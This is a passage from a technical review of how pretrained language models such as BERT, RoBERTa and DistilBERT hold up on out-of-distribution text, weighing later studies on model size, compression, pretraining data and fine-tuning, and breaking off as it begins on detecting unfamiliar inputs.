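The paper shows the ALBERT results only in a chart without exact figures, but its tables allow a comparison of the two BERT sizes. A negative gap means the score was higher on the OOD data.

| Trained on → tested on | BERT Base | Gap | BERT Large | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN → Daily Mail | 53.2 → 46.7 | 6.6 | 67.2 → 59.8 | 7.4 |
| Daily Mail → CNN | 48.2 → 51.8 | −3.6 | 61.2 → 65.5 | −4.3 |
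| SST-2 → IMDb | 91.9 → 87.5 | 4.4 | 93.6 → 88.3 | 5.3 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 4.3 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 4.3 |
| Telephone → Letters | 81.4 → 82.3 | −0.9 | 84.0 → 85.1 | −1.0 |
| Telephone → Face-to-Face | 81.4 → 80.8 | 0.7 | 84.0 → 83.2 | 0.8 |
| Images → MSRvid | 91.8 → 89.5 | 2.3 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 2.3 |
| MSRvid → Images | 92.4 → 85.8 | 6.6 | 93.9 → 86.8 | 7.1 |
| Headlines → MSRpar | 87.0 → 69.9 | 17.1 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 24.7 |
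| MSRpar → Headlines | 78.8 → 73.0 | 5.8 | 81.6 → 71.7 | 9.9 |

BERT Large has the larger gap on six of these ten shifts but the higher OOD score on eight. On Yelp, the two sizes score nearly the same on unfamiliar cuisines, averaging 90.5% (Base) and 90.9% (Large). So the data support the claim about the gap, but they don't show that a larger BERT is usually a worse choice for unfamiliar text.

In the shift from CNN to Daily Mail, BERT Large has a slightly larger gap than BERT Base (7.4 points against 6.6), but its accuracy on the Daily Mail questions is 13.1 points higher. The difference in gap probably reflects the harder Daily Mail questions, since each model scores only about 1.5 points lower on them than the same model trained on Daily Mail articles.

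When BERT Large is trained on news headlines and tested on MSRpar, the other set of news sentences, it loses 24.7 points, a bigger drop than BERT Base's, and scores 6.3 points lower than BERT Base. A harder test set can't explain this, because BERT Large outscores BERT Base on MSRpar when both are trained on it. BERT Base also scores higher in the reverse shift, though by only 1.3 points. But the study reports one score per model, and BERT Large can be unstable on small training sets, so these results don't establish that size itself hurts performance.

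### Re-tests with fine-tuned models

Awadalla and colleagues tested the size claim directly, although they restated it more strongly, as saying that size does not affect robustness at all. They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models of several sizes on SQuAD and plotted each model's parameter count against its average effective robustness (how far its OOD score lies above what its ID score predicts). Comparing sizes within one family kept the architecture and pretraining data the same. They found no strong correlation between parameter count and effective robustness.

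This supports the 2020 result but addresses a slightly different question, since a larger model can have a smaller gap without any extra effective robustness. For example, in the question-answering scores that Miller, Krauth and colleagues published in 2020, BERT Large had a smaller gap than BERT Base on Amazon reviews, Reddit and the *New York Times*.

Awadalla and colleagues found one possible exception. When they fine-tuned some models on only a few examples, in a format where the model writes out its answer after a prompt, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo were more robust than the rest. These two were the only ones with more than a billion parameters, but they also differed from some of the others in architecture, so the team did not determine the cause. The advantage shrank as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024, which made the GPT models more accurate on SQuAD but lowered their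 effective robustness.

Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tried a wider range of tasks. They used five sizes of BERT, from Tiny, with 2 layers, to Large, with 24. It is hard to find two sizes with exactly the same ID accuracy, so they trained each size on samples of many different sizes and interpolated between the results. This gave them an estimate of each model's OOD score at any given ID score. The effect of size depended on the task:

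- In sentiment analysis, larger models were substantially more robust on average.
- In textual entailment and question answering, size made almost no difference to average robustness.
- On the shift from SST-2 to IMDb, larger models were less robust.

The last of these shifts, from SST-2 to IMDb, is one of the original 2020 tests. Larger models did better on SST-2 but no better on IMDb, so their effective robustness fell. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length, since a model trained on single sentences has to handle whole paragraphs, and they argue that a larger BERT is no better at this. The 2020 scores fit that account fairly well, as BERT Large gains 1.7 points over BERT Base on SST-2 but only 0.8 on IMDb. A model can overcome the difference in length, though, since T5-11B later scored 95.3% on IMDb after training on SST-2.

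The main contrary result comes from Calderon and colleagues, who found that larger fine-tuned models lost less performance when the domain changed, especially in classification. They compared two sizes of RoBERTa and four of DeBERTa, and used T5 and BART models for text generation. Differences in difficulty between domains don't affect their average drop, so it is better evidence about the gap than the 2020 tables.

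The result from Calderon and colleagues still doesn't show that size affects robustness separately from accuracy. The larger models were also more accurate on familiar domains, and the study measured raw drops, not drops relative to a trend. The results are compatible, since larger models often have smaller gaps because they make fewer mistakes everywhere, but they rarely do better than their ID accuracy predicts.

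Calderon and colleagues saw a similar tendency in models prompted with four solved examples, but individual comparisons vary. They report results for Microsoft's Orca 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The 13-billion version has a smaller average drop on three of the seven tasks and a larger one on the other four. On sentiment, the drop is 1.7 points for the 7-billion version and 0.3 for the 13-billion version. On aspect-based sentiment, where a model judges opinions about particular features of a product, the drops are 2.1 and 3.4. The 13-billion version scores higher on unfamiliar domains in all seven tasks.

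### Is computer vision different?

Hendrycks and colleagues contrasted their result with computer vision, citing three papers in which larger networks had smaller gaps. Those papers deal with corrupted images such as blurred ones, training against adversarial attacks, and photographs that researchers selected because they fool a classifier. None of these is much like moving from one newspaper to another, so the kind of shift may explain part of the contrast.

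Larger image classifiers show little benefit on some other shifts. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tests ordinary classifiers of increasing size on three datasets. Larger networks did no better on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. Size also made no difference on Camelyon17, the tumour images from different hospitals. On FMoW, a set of satellite images, accuracy improved from ResNet-50 to the deeper ResNet-101, but not with further increases in size.

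The contrast is even weaker when measured by effective robustness instead of the gap. On the rebuilt ImageNet, better image classifiers had smaller gaps but stayed close to a common line. Awadalla and colleagues describe their question-answering results as qualitatively similar to those in image classification.

### Larger language models

The models in the 2020 study had at most a few hundred million parameters. More recent tests include models with up to 405 billion, and most of them find that larger models lose less performance, with the biggest improvements among the smaller models. However, many of these tests alter the input artificially, so they don't directly repeat the 2020 experiment.

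*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tests models on text that is unchanged but split into tokens in unusual ways. On mathematical problems in several languages, the relative loss falls from 14.65% for a model with 4 billion parameters to 10.84% for one with 14 billion, with most of the improvement between 4 and 8 billion. On multiple-choice tests, the smallest model often failed to follow instructions at all, which made its robustness scores close to meaningless. Some of the apparent gain from size may therefore come from following instructions better.

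*Lost in the Noise* (2026) adds distracting material to the prompts of models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters from Qwen3, an open family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Larger models generally lost less performance, but the improvements were modest apart from a jump between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the two largest models performed almost identically.

The same levelling off appears in *FLUKE* (2025), which makes small changes to school maths problems and tests three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The table shows the benchmark's "unrobustness" percentages, where lower is better, for five of the eleven kinds of change and the average of all eleven.

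| Change to the problem | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Capitalization | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Active or passive voice | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Replaced concept | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of all eleven | 10.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 |

The paper describes the effect of size as diminishing, but its figures show the largest model doing worse than the middle one on seven of the eleven changes. Differences of a few points could be noise, so it is safer to conclude that going beyond 70 billion parameters brought no clear benefit. Negation remained hard for models of every size.

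*ThinkBench* (2025), which rewrites reasoning questions, also finds smaller models less robust, especially in the Llama 3.1 family. The gaps between original and rewritten scores are hard to interpret because some models had probably seen the original questions during training. A model that has memorized the answers will do worse on the rewritten questions even if it reasons equally well on both.

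Natural variation in text gives a more mixed picture. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 language models on three collections of text and measured how well they predicted writing from different countries. They assumed that error E falls with training computation F as a power law,

E(F) = αF^(−β),

where α sets the starting level and β the rate of improvement. The ratio of the error on one kind of text to the error on a baseline is then

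G(F) = γF^(Δβ), with Δβ = β(baseline) − β(other text).

Here γ is the ratio of the two starting levels. The relative gap narrows if Δβ is negative, because error on the other text falls faster than error on the baseline, and widens if Δβ is positive, even though both errors are falling.

Held and colleagues found that, for each tenfold increase in computation, the relative gap with American English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5% for Canadian English but widened by 0.3 to 0.8% for Nigerian English and 0.5 to 0.9% for Sri Lankan English. It hardly changed for Singaporean English. The models improved on every variety, so OOD performance rose even where the gap widened. Varieties with more speakers online tended to catch up faster, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across ten countries or regions.

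Held and colleagues also varied model size and the amount of training text separately. Making the models larger with a fixed amount of text changed the relative gaps, but giving a small model more text barely changed them. Subjects behaved differently from dialects. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, the humanities and other subjects moved closer to science and mathematics as computation increased. For models trained on one collection of text, the relative gap for the humanities fell from 29% to under 5%.

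Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, seem at first to disagree with this. They plotted models' prediction error on one dataset against their error on another, using more than 6,000 checkpoints saved during training. Models with the same pretraining data fell on the same curve whatever their depth or width, though larger models were further along it. This resembles Awadalla and colleagues' result, but these models were not fine-tuned.

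The two findings are compatible if the curve implies a gap that widens or narrows as models improve. The different effects of size and data in Held and colleagues' test are harder to explain, because models on a single curve that have the same error should also have the same gap, whether they reached that error through size or data. But the dialect effects in that test are well under 1% per tenfold increase and might be too small to notice on Mayilvahanan and colleagues' plots.

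An older result in favour of size is weaker evidence than it might seem. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) gives OpenAI's InstructGPT models solved examples from SST-2 and tests them on a Rotten Tomatoes dataset, or the reverse, with the usual labels replaced by unrelated words. Small models lost up to 36%, while the largest had no significant loss. But SST-2's sentences also come from Rotten Tomatoes, so the small models' large losses look more like trouble with an odd task than a failure to handle a new source.

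### How distillation affected robustness in 2020

DistilBERT begins with half of BERT Base's layers, copied from every second layer of the original. It then trains on unlabelled text with BERT Base as its teacher. For each hidden word, the teacher assigns a probability tᵢ to every word i in the vocabulary and the student assigns sᵢ. The central part of the training objective is to minimise

−Σ tᵢ log sᵢ,

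which is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Suppose the hidden word in "a truly ___ film" is "great". Ordinary pretraining rewards the network only for predicting "great", while the teacher's probabilities also carry the information that "good" or "awful" would fit and "Tuesday" would not. Other parts of the objective reward the student for predicting the actual word and for producing internal vectors that point the same way as the teacher's.

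DistilBERT is distilled before it learns any particular task. A developer then fine-tunes it on labelled examples, just as she would BERT, without using the teacher model.

Hendrycks and colleagues based their warning about distillation on ReCoRD. DistilBERT's score falls 10.2 points from CNN to Daily Mail, from 45.0 to 34.8, while BERT Base's falls 6.6. But the harder Daily Mail questions account for most of this drop too. On those questions, DistilBERT scores only 1.9 points lower when trained on CNN instead of Daily Mail articles, compared with 1.5 for BERT Base. The result is also a poor example of harm that ordinary testing hides, since DistilBERT already scores 8.2 points below BERT Base on CNN.

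Results on the other datasets are mixed. On MNLI, DistilBERT's accuracy falls by 1.9 points from Telephone to Letters, while BERT Base's rises by 0.9. On Yelp, after training on reviews of American restaurants, DistilBERT's accuracy rises by 1.8 to 2.6 points on the other three cuisines and BERT Base's by 0.2 to 1.2. Across all twelve pairs of different training and test cuisines, DistilBERT averages 91.6% accuracy and BERT Base 90.5%. The study's generalization results therefore only weakly support the claim that distillation reduces robustness, although DistilBERT was worse than BERT Base at detecting OOD inputs.

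### Later tests of compressed models

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues found better evidence of harm in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2021). They compared BERT Base with smaller versions on three tasks, averaging three runs of each. They tested two distilled models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, and two six-layer networks made without distillation, one consisting of BERT's first six layers and the other pretrained from scratch.

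They also tested pruning, which removes parts of a network. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero during fine-tuning until it has removed a chosen share.

| Model | MNLI (ID) | HANS | FEVER (ID) | Symmetric FEVER | QQP (ID) | PAWS (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 | 90.9 | 48.9 |
| DistilBERT | 82.3 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 51.9 | 89.9 | 48.1 |
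| MiniLM | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.2 | 53.4 | 89.9 | 46.8 |
| First six layers | 80.8 | 51.6 | 84.4 | 52.6 | 90.0 | 46.0 |
| Six layers from scratch | 81.6 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 54.7 | 90.0 | 46.4 |
| 20% of weights pruned | 84.4 | 55.5 | 86.5 | 57.0 | 90.7 | 47.2 |
| 60% of weights pruned | 83.4 | 52.8 | 86.3 | 56.9 | 90.2 | 45.9 |

DistilBERT is 1.9 points behind BERT Base on MNLI but 8.6 points behind on HANS, where it does barely better than guessing. In FEVER, models judge whether evidence supports a claim, and the symmetric version keeps them from relying on shortcuts in the claim's wording. DistilBERT is 1.7 points behind on FEVER and 7.0 behind on the symmetric version. On PAWS it loses almost nothing extra. The difference is 0.8 points on the Wikipedia pairs in the table and 0.1 on the smaller set of Quora pairs, so the harm depends on the task even for a single compressed model.

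A six-layer network trained without distillation loses most of the robustness that distilled models lose. Du and colleagues compared each model's relative loss on OOD data with BERT Base's, where a ratio above 1 means a larger loss. The average ratio was 1.159 for DistilBERT and 1.162 for MiniLM, which are both distilled. Without distillation, it was 1.155 for BERT's first six layers and 1.130 for the network pretrained from scratch. Du and colleagues conclude that the compression process plays a significant role, but these differences look too small to support that.

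Training length may also matter. Du and colleagues fine-tuned every model for five passes through the data, while Tu and colleagues had found that BERT Base kept improving on HANS until about the tenth pass. Smaller networks might need even longer to learn from the rare examples that contradict a shortcut.

Pruning is the clearest case of compression reducing OOD accuracy with little or no loss of ID accuracy. BERT Base with a fifth of its weights removed scores slightly higher on MNLI but 4.3 points lower on HANS. Removing 28 of its 144 attention heads, the components that mix information between tokens, leaves MNLI accuracy within 0.2 points of the original but lowers HANS accuracy by 4.3 to 6.1 points. A developer who checked only ID accuracy would miss these losses, which is the mistake Hendrycks and colleagues had warned about.

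Du and colleagues traced the problem to shortcuts. They divided MNLI's ordinary test examples into easy ones, which a shortcut can solve, and hard ones. The accuracy gap between the two groups grew from 16.1 points with 40% of the weights removed to 22.7 points with 85% removed. They designed a form of distillation that estimates how hard each training example is and adjusts the teacher's outputs accordingly. It improved OOD accuracy without lowering ID accuracy, so some of the damage is avoidable.

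*KroneckerBERT* (2021) replaces BERT's large weight matrices with products of smaller ones and uses distillation during both pretraining and fine-tuning. The compressed model did slightly better than BERT Base on two challenge sets, PAWS (after training on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset) and HANS (after training on RTE, a small entailment dataset). Small training sets make such comparisons noisy, but together with DistilBERT's results on Yelp and PAWS, they suggest that compression does not always harm robustness. The effect seems to depend on the method, the task and the amount removed.

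Hendrycks and colleagues also warned about quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Quantization keeps every layer, so the losses of six-layer or pruned networks do not reliably predict its effects, and a quantized model needs its own OOD test.

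## Why pretraining might help: data, training objective and architecture

Hendrycks and colleagues left the cause of the transformers' robustness to future work, but they discussed three partial explanations. Pretrained transformers learn from a lot of text, that text is diverse, and the training is self-supervised, which means that the model learns by predicting hidden words in the text and nobody has to label anything. For each, they cited work on images in which the same factor had helped. Their own experiments don't separate the three, and most of the later experiments that do separate them also use images.

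### More text

Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that the quantity of data can't fully explain BERT's robustness, because BERT's pretraining text has roughly 3 billion tokens and GloVe's has roughly 840 billion. BERT is trained on its text about 40 times over, but even counting those repetitions the total is roughly 120 billion tokens, a seventh of GloVe's.

The argument shows that the number of tokens doesn't explain the difference between GloVe and BERT, but more text may still help either method. Extra text can only refine GloVe's single vector for each word, whereas it can improve every layer of BERT's network during pretraining.

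The same comparison is a problem for the idea that diverse data explains the robustness, although the 2020 paper doesn't mention this. GloVe was trained on web text, which is presumably more varied than the books and Wikipedia articles used for BERT. If varied text were enough, the GloVe models should have been more robust, but all three had larger average drops than BERT Base on sentence similarity and film reviews. Diversity can therefore be only part of the explanation, and only for a method that can make use of it.

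### RoBERTa and BERT Large

The study's evidence for diversity is that RoBERTa had smaller average drops than BERT Large on STS-B, the film reviews and ReCoRD (on Yelp they were equal). RoBERTa's text includes everything in BERT's, plus 76 gigabytes of news articles, 38 gigabytes of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and 31 gigabytes of story-like web text. But Liu and colleagues changed several other things when they built RoBERTa:

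- **Training length.** RoBERTa trained for 500,000 steps with about 8,000 sequences in each batch, and BERT for a million steps with 256. RoBERTa therefore processed about 16 times as many sequences.
- **Masking.** BERT's training data came with ten fixed versions of each sequence, each with different words hidden. RoBERTa's procedure chose new words to hide every time.
- **Objective.** RoBERTa dropped the exercise with consecutive passages.
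- **Input.** RoBERTa trained only on full-length sequences, whereas BERT used shorter ones for the first 90% of its training.
- **Vocabulary.** RoBERTa has 50,000 word pieces and BERT 30,000, which adds about 20 million parameters to the Large size.

Liu and colleagues made some of these changes in stages, so their results roughly show how much each stage contributed. All the scores below are in-distribution.

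| Model | Text | Steps | MNLI | SST-2 | SQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | BERT's | 1,000,000 (small batches) | 86.6 | 93.7 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa | BERT's | 100,000 | 89.0 | 95.3 | 93.6 |
| RoBERTa | All 160 GB | 100,000 | 89.3 | 95.6 | 94.0 |
| RoBERTa | All 160 GB | 300,000 | 90.0 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| RoBERTa | All 160 GB | 500,000 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 94.6 |

The new training recipe, applied to BERT's text, accounts for roughly two thirds of RoBERTa's lead over BERT Large, while the additional text accounts for only about a tenth. These figures may understate the value of the additional text, since a larger corpus might help mainly when training is longer, and the table has no model trained for 500,000 steps on BERT's text alone. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effect of a corpus's size from that of its variety.

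Extra text might still matter more on unfamiliar data than these scores suggest. To find out, researchers would need to fine-tune the second and third models in the table and test both on the 2020 shifts, then compare two corpora of equal size but different variety. The comparison between RoBERTa and BERT Large shows that some combination of changes improved robustness, but it is weak evidence that data diversity did so.

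### Pretraining without any outside text

In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) tested how much the self-supervised objective achieves without outside text. For each of ten datasets, they pretrained a transformer with random initial weights on only the text of the training set, ignoring the labels, and then fine-tuned it on the same examples with their labels. The datasets contained between 27 megabytes and 1.4 gigabytes of text each.

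Their main model was a small ELECTRA with 14 million parameters. In ELECTRA's pretraining, one network fills in hidden words and another learns to spot which words are substitutes. Krishna and colleagues compared three versions of the model and defined the benefit of their method as

(own-text score − random-weights score) / (standard score − random-weights score),

where the standard model is an ELECTRA pretrained on books and Wikipedia. A benefit of 100% means that the task's own text did as much good as the large corpus.

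| Dataset | Random weights | Own text | Standard | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 91.8 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 131% |
| Amazon (sentiment) | 93.9 | 96.3 | 96.1 | 106% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 82.9 | 90.7 | 90.3 | 104% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 50.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 100% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 65.5 | 78.4 | 82.3 | 77% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 15.8 | 63.0 | 76.0 | 78% |

The average benefit over the ten classification datasets, which don't include SQuAD, was 104%. The most striking case was PAWS, where a model trained on the labelled pairs without pretraining scored 50%, which is chance, while one first trained to predict words in those same sentences scored 97.5%. A larger RoBERTa model showed similar results, getting over 85% of the usual benefit on nine of the ten datasets.

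This is good evidence that much of the accuracy people credit to huge corpora comes from the objective, but it doesn't show whether the models are robust, because each test set came from the same source as the training data. The two kinds of pretraining also produced models that made different errors. On MNLI, exactly one of the two was right on 14.8% of the examples, compared with 6 to 7% for two copies that differed only in their fine-tuning. Models that perform similarly on familiar text might therefore perform differently on unfamiliar text. For example, a model trained only on the short sentences of SST-2 could easily do worse on full-length reviews than one pretrained on whole books.

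### Is the transformer itself responsible?

A transformer without pretraining is not a strong model at this scale. The ELECTRA with random weights scored 15.8 on SQuAD, while the LSTM-based BiDAF, which uses pretrained word vectors, scores about 77. Tu and colleagues' BERT Base with random weights did worse on MNLI than the older ESIM, and no better than chance on HANS. The architecture alone therefore can't explain the 2020 results, although it may make pretraining more effective.

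The missing comparison is an LSTM or ConvNet with BERT's pretraining, tested on the same shifts. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022) did something close to this for images in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned several convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, from AlexNet to more recent designs. With ImageNet pretraining, all of them showed effective robustness at some point during fine-tuning, but with random starting weights none showed a significant amount. So pretraining can make a convolutional network more robust too, at least for part of fine-tuning.

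For text, *LLMs on the Line* also points to pretraining data rather than depth or width, but its models were not fine-tuned, so it is only indirect evidence about BERT and ConvNets.

### Quantity and diversity in image models

Researchers have run more controlled experiments on pretraining data with images, and the two most relevant papers seem to disagree. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match 400 million images with their captions. CLIP loses about 6 points of accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, where most ImageNet classifiers lose 12.

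To test whether captions explained CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the captions and another on the ordinary labels, using the same photographs. Both followed roughly the same trend, and neither was nearly as robust as CLIP. They also trained a model on YFCC, a collection of 15 million Flickr photographs, first using the images alone and then using labels found by simple word matching in the captions. This model had about the same effective robustness as a CLIP model trained on the full captions.

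Several self-supervised methods also had little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet. This counts against the third of the 2020 explanations, at least for images. Fang and colleagues conclude that the more diverse training distribution is the main cause, but they varied the source of the images, and ImageNet and YFCC differ in many ways besides diversity.

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, did vary diversity directly. They pretrained networks on different selections of labelled images and then fine-tuned them on iWildCam, where a model identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras. The OOD test used cameras that were not in the training data. They found that:

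- Quantity mattered most. Pretraining on 25,000 images already gave a clear gain in robustness over no pretraining, but 5,000 gave almost none.
- With the total number of images fixed, having four times as many classes made no difference compared with having four times as many images per class.
- Drawing each class from more subclasses, such as more breeds of dog, had no effect.
- Pretraining on 600 kinds of objects gave the same effective robustness as pretraining on 400 kinds of animals, although the task was to recognise animals.

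The disagreement may come from fine-tuning. CLIP classifies ImageNet pictures without any training on ImageNet, so no later training can mask the effects of its pretraining data. The networks in the iWildCam experiments were fine-tuned on about 129,000 photographs, which could erase the effects of differences between pretraining sets. BERT is also fine-tuned, so the iWildCam experiments are the closer parallel, and in them the quantity of pretraining data mattered more than its diversity. But they cover only one shift in one task, and diversity may matter differently for photographs than for text.

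### Were the "new" domains already in the pretraining data?

Pretrained transformers might be more robust simply because their pretraining data included text similar to the test data. SST-2 contains no full-length film reviews, but RoBERTa's pretraining text came partly from the open web and probably included many. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SST-2 and evaluated on IMDb would then be tested on a kind of text it had seen in pretraining, though not in fine-tuning.

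Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on CLIP in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. About 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, a standard OOD test, had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was 69% on sketches with a duplicate in the data and 35% on those with no similar counterpart.

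They then removed every LAION image that was more similar to a test picture than anything in ImageNet was, and trained CLIP again. If near-copies explained CLIP's robustness, the retrained model should have been no more robust than an ordinary ImageNet model. Its performance dropped on some benchmarks but stayed high overall. In another experiment, they removed the 50 million or more most similar images from a 200-million-image version of LAION, and accuracy fell much faster than when they removed images at random. Both results make sense if CLIP needs data of broadly the right kind but not close matches to the test pictures.

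The iWildCam results also limit how much of the robustness can be explained by pretraining data covering the test data. Images of objects cover animals poorly and computer-generated fractals don't cover them at all, yet Ramanujan and colleagues found that even pretraining on fractals gave some robustness.

A crude check of the 2020 tables gives no real support to the idea that coverage explains RoBERTa's robustness on text. Nearly half of RoBERTa's pretraining text is news, so if coverage were the explanation, its advantage should be greatest on shifts between news sources. This seems true in comparison with BERT Large, since RoBERTa's drop is 7 to 9 points smaller on the two news shifts in STS-B and only about 2.5 points smaller on the two caption shifts. But the pattern disappears in comparison with BERT Base, where the differences are 1.3 and 2.9 points for news and 2.4 and 2.0 for captions.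 RoBERTa's larger advantage over BERT Large on news arises because BERT Large did badly on those sentences, perhaps due to unstable fine-tuning.

GloVe's web corpus probably contained film reviews too, yet the GloVe models still lost more accuracy than the pretrained Transformers. Having similar text in the pretraining data therefore can't be sufficient for robustness, though it might be necessary. The 2020 study defines OOD by the task's training data, so its results hold whether or not such overlap explains them. A developer may not care why a classifier copes with IMDb reviews, but the reason matters a great deal to anyone who expects the same classifier to cope with a kind of text that didn't exist during pretraining.

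### Filling in what the training data leave open

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, offer a theory of when pretraining should help. Their simplest case is a linear classifier with weights w, trained on inputs x with labels y = +1 or −1 by minimising the logistic loss

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y w·x)).

Its gradient is

∇L(w) = −Σ y x / (1 + exp(y w·x)),

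which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Each step of gradient descent therefore moves w only in directions that occur among those inputs. Any part of w perpendicular to all of them keeps its starting value, and the final weights are

ŵ = w\* + w₀⊥,

where w\* depends only on the training data and w₀⊥ is the perpendicular part of the starting weights.

For example, if a bag-of-words classifier is trained on reviews that never contain "superb", no training step changes that word's weight. If the starting weights are random, the word's effect on predictions is arbitrary. Pretraining could supply a sensible weight. But if "not" occurs in the training data and happens to be a misleading clue, training leads to the same weight whatever its starting value.

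As a rule of thumb, then, pretraining helps a model extrapolate beyond its training data but does not correct biases in that data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on altered ImageNet pictures. When a coloured tint was a clue to the label in training but not in the test, pretrained models showed almost no effective robustness. When the test pictures had tints absent from training, or were upside down, pretrained models did much better than the trend. Natural shifts followed a similar pattern. Among 55 pretrained models, some were far above the trend on sketches, but the best was only 1.8 points above it on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, whose pictures closely resemble the originals.

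The rule fits some of the results on text. IMDb's long reviews contain much that SST-2's short sentences lack, and pretraining helps there. HANS fits less well, because Tu and colleagues found that pretraining does help against the shortcut it tests for when the training data contain enough counterexamples. The linear theory can't explain this, because in it the training data alone determine how a classifier treats familiar kinds of input. A deep network's starting weights seem to affect both which patterns it learns from the training data and how it handles inputs unlike those data.

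### How fine-tuning can undo the benefit

In the linear model, training leaves the useful part of the starting weights alone. With a second layer, it can make that part less useful without changing it. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, worked out how this happens. They split a network into a pretrained part B, which turns an input x into features Bx, and a new output layer v, so that the prediction is v·Bx. Linear probing trains only v, and fine-tuning trains both. For one example with squared error, the gradient for B is

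2(v·Bx − y) v xᵀ.

For a direction u perpendicular to all the training inputs, xᵀu = 0, so Bu never changes. The damage then happens in four steps:

1. The output layer starts with random or zero weights, so the first predictions are badly wrong.
2. Training corrects the errors by changing v and B together.
3. The features change in the directions that the training inputs cover and stay the same in all others.
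4. The output layer ends up suited to the changed features, and misreads the unchanged ones that matter for OOD inputs.

For example, suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂, pretraining has found that feature, and x₂ = 0 in all the training data. Linear probing, which trains only the output weight v, learns v = 1 and is right on every input. Fine-tuning from v = 0 in very small steps also changes the feature, and ends with v ≈ 0.79 and a weight of about 1.27 on x₁. The product of these is 1, so the model is right on every training example. But the feature's weight on x₂ is still 1, so the model predicts 0.79 instead of 1 when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

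Kumar and colleagues then compared the methods on ten distribution shifts in image data, including one from sketches to photographs and paintings. They also tried linear probing followed by fine-tuning, which gives the output layer a good starting point, so the features need to change less.

| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
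| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuning did better than linear probing on the two mildest shifts. This is consistent with the theory, which assumes a large shift and good pretrained features. The direct evidence for distortion is weaker. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images only about 13% further than those of OOD images. The success of the combined method is stronger evidence, because the theory predicted it.

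Andreassen and colleagues measured the effective robustness of image models after each pass through the data during fine-tuning. It rose and then declined. By the end of training, it had vanished on the rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while some of it remained on two harder ImageNet shifts. OOD accuracy kept rising during the decline, but the models lost their lead over ordinary models with the same ID accuracy. Stopping fine-tuning when effective robustness peaked would therefore produce a model that made more mistakes than one trained to the end.

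Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the decline. Fine-tuning a network on CIFAR-10 cut its accuracy on its original ImageNet task from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images back into the training data kept that accuracy at 63% but didn't preserve any more of the network's effective robustness. The decline also isn't universal, since Ramanujan and colleagues saw no such trend on iWildCam.

All of these fine-tuning experiments used images, and the evidence from text is mixed. In the closest parallel, Awadalla and colleagues found that GPT models lost effective robustness on question answering as the number of fine-tuning examples grew. By contrast, BERT Base's accuracy on HANS kept rising long after its MNLI accuracy had levelled off. The image results are therefore a reason to try linear probing before fine-tuning a language model, but not to stop fine-tuning early.

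## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Better generalization helps only with inputs that have a correct label. A motorcycle post sent to a film-review classifier has none, so the system needs to detect that the post is out-of-distribution (OOD). Hendrycks and colleagues defined robustness to include both generalization and OOD detection.

### Using low confidence as a warning

The detector in the 2020 study needs no training of its own. A sentiment classifier gives a text x one probability for "positive" and one for "negative", which add up to 1. The larger of the two is the classifier's confidence, and the anomaly score is its negative:

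score(x) = −max p(y | x), taking the maximum over the labels y.

A text gets the highest possible score, −0.5, when the classifier is undecided, and −1 when it is certain. The system flags every text that scores above a chosen threshold. Hendrycks had already proposed this method with Kevin Gimpel, and the team considered it the best one available to a developer with no outliers to train on.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained eleven of their models on SST-2 and compared the scores of SST-2 test sentences with those of texts from five other sources:

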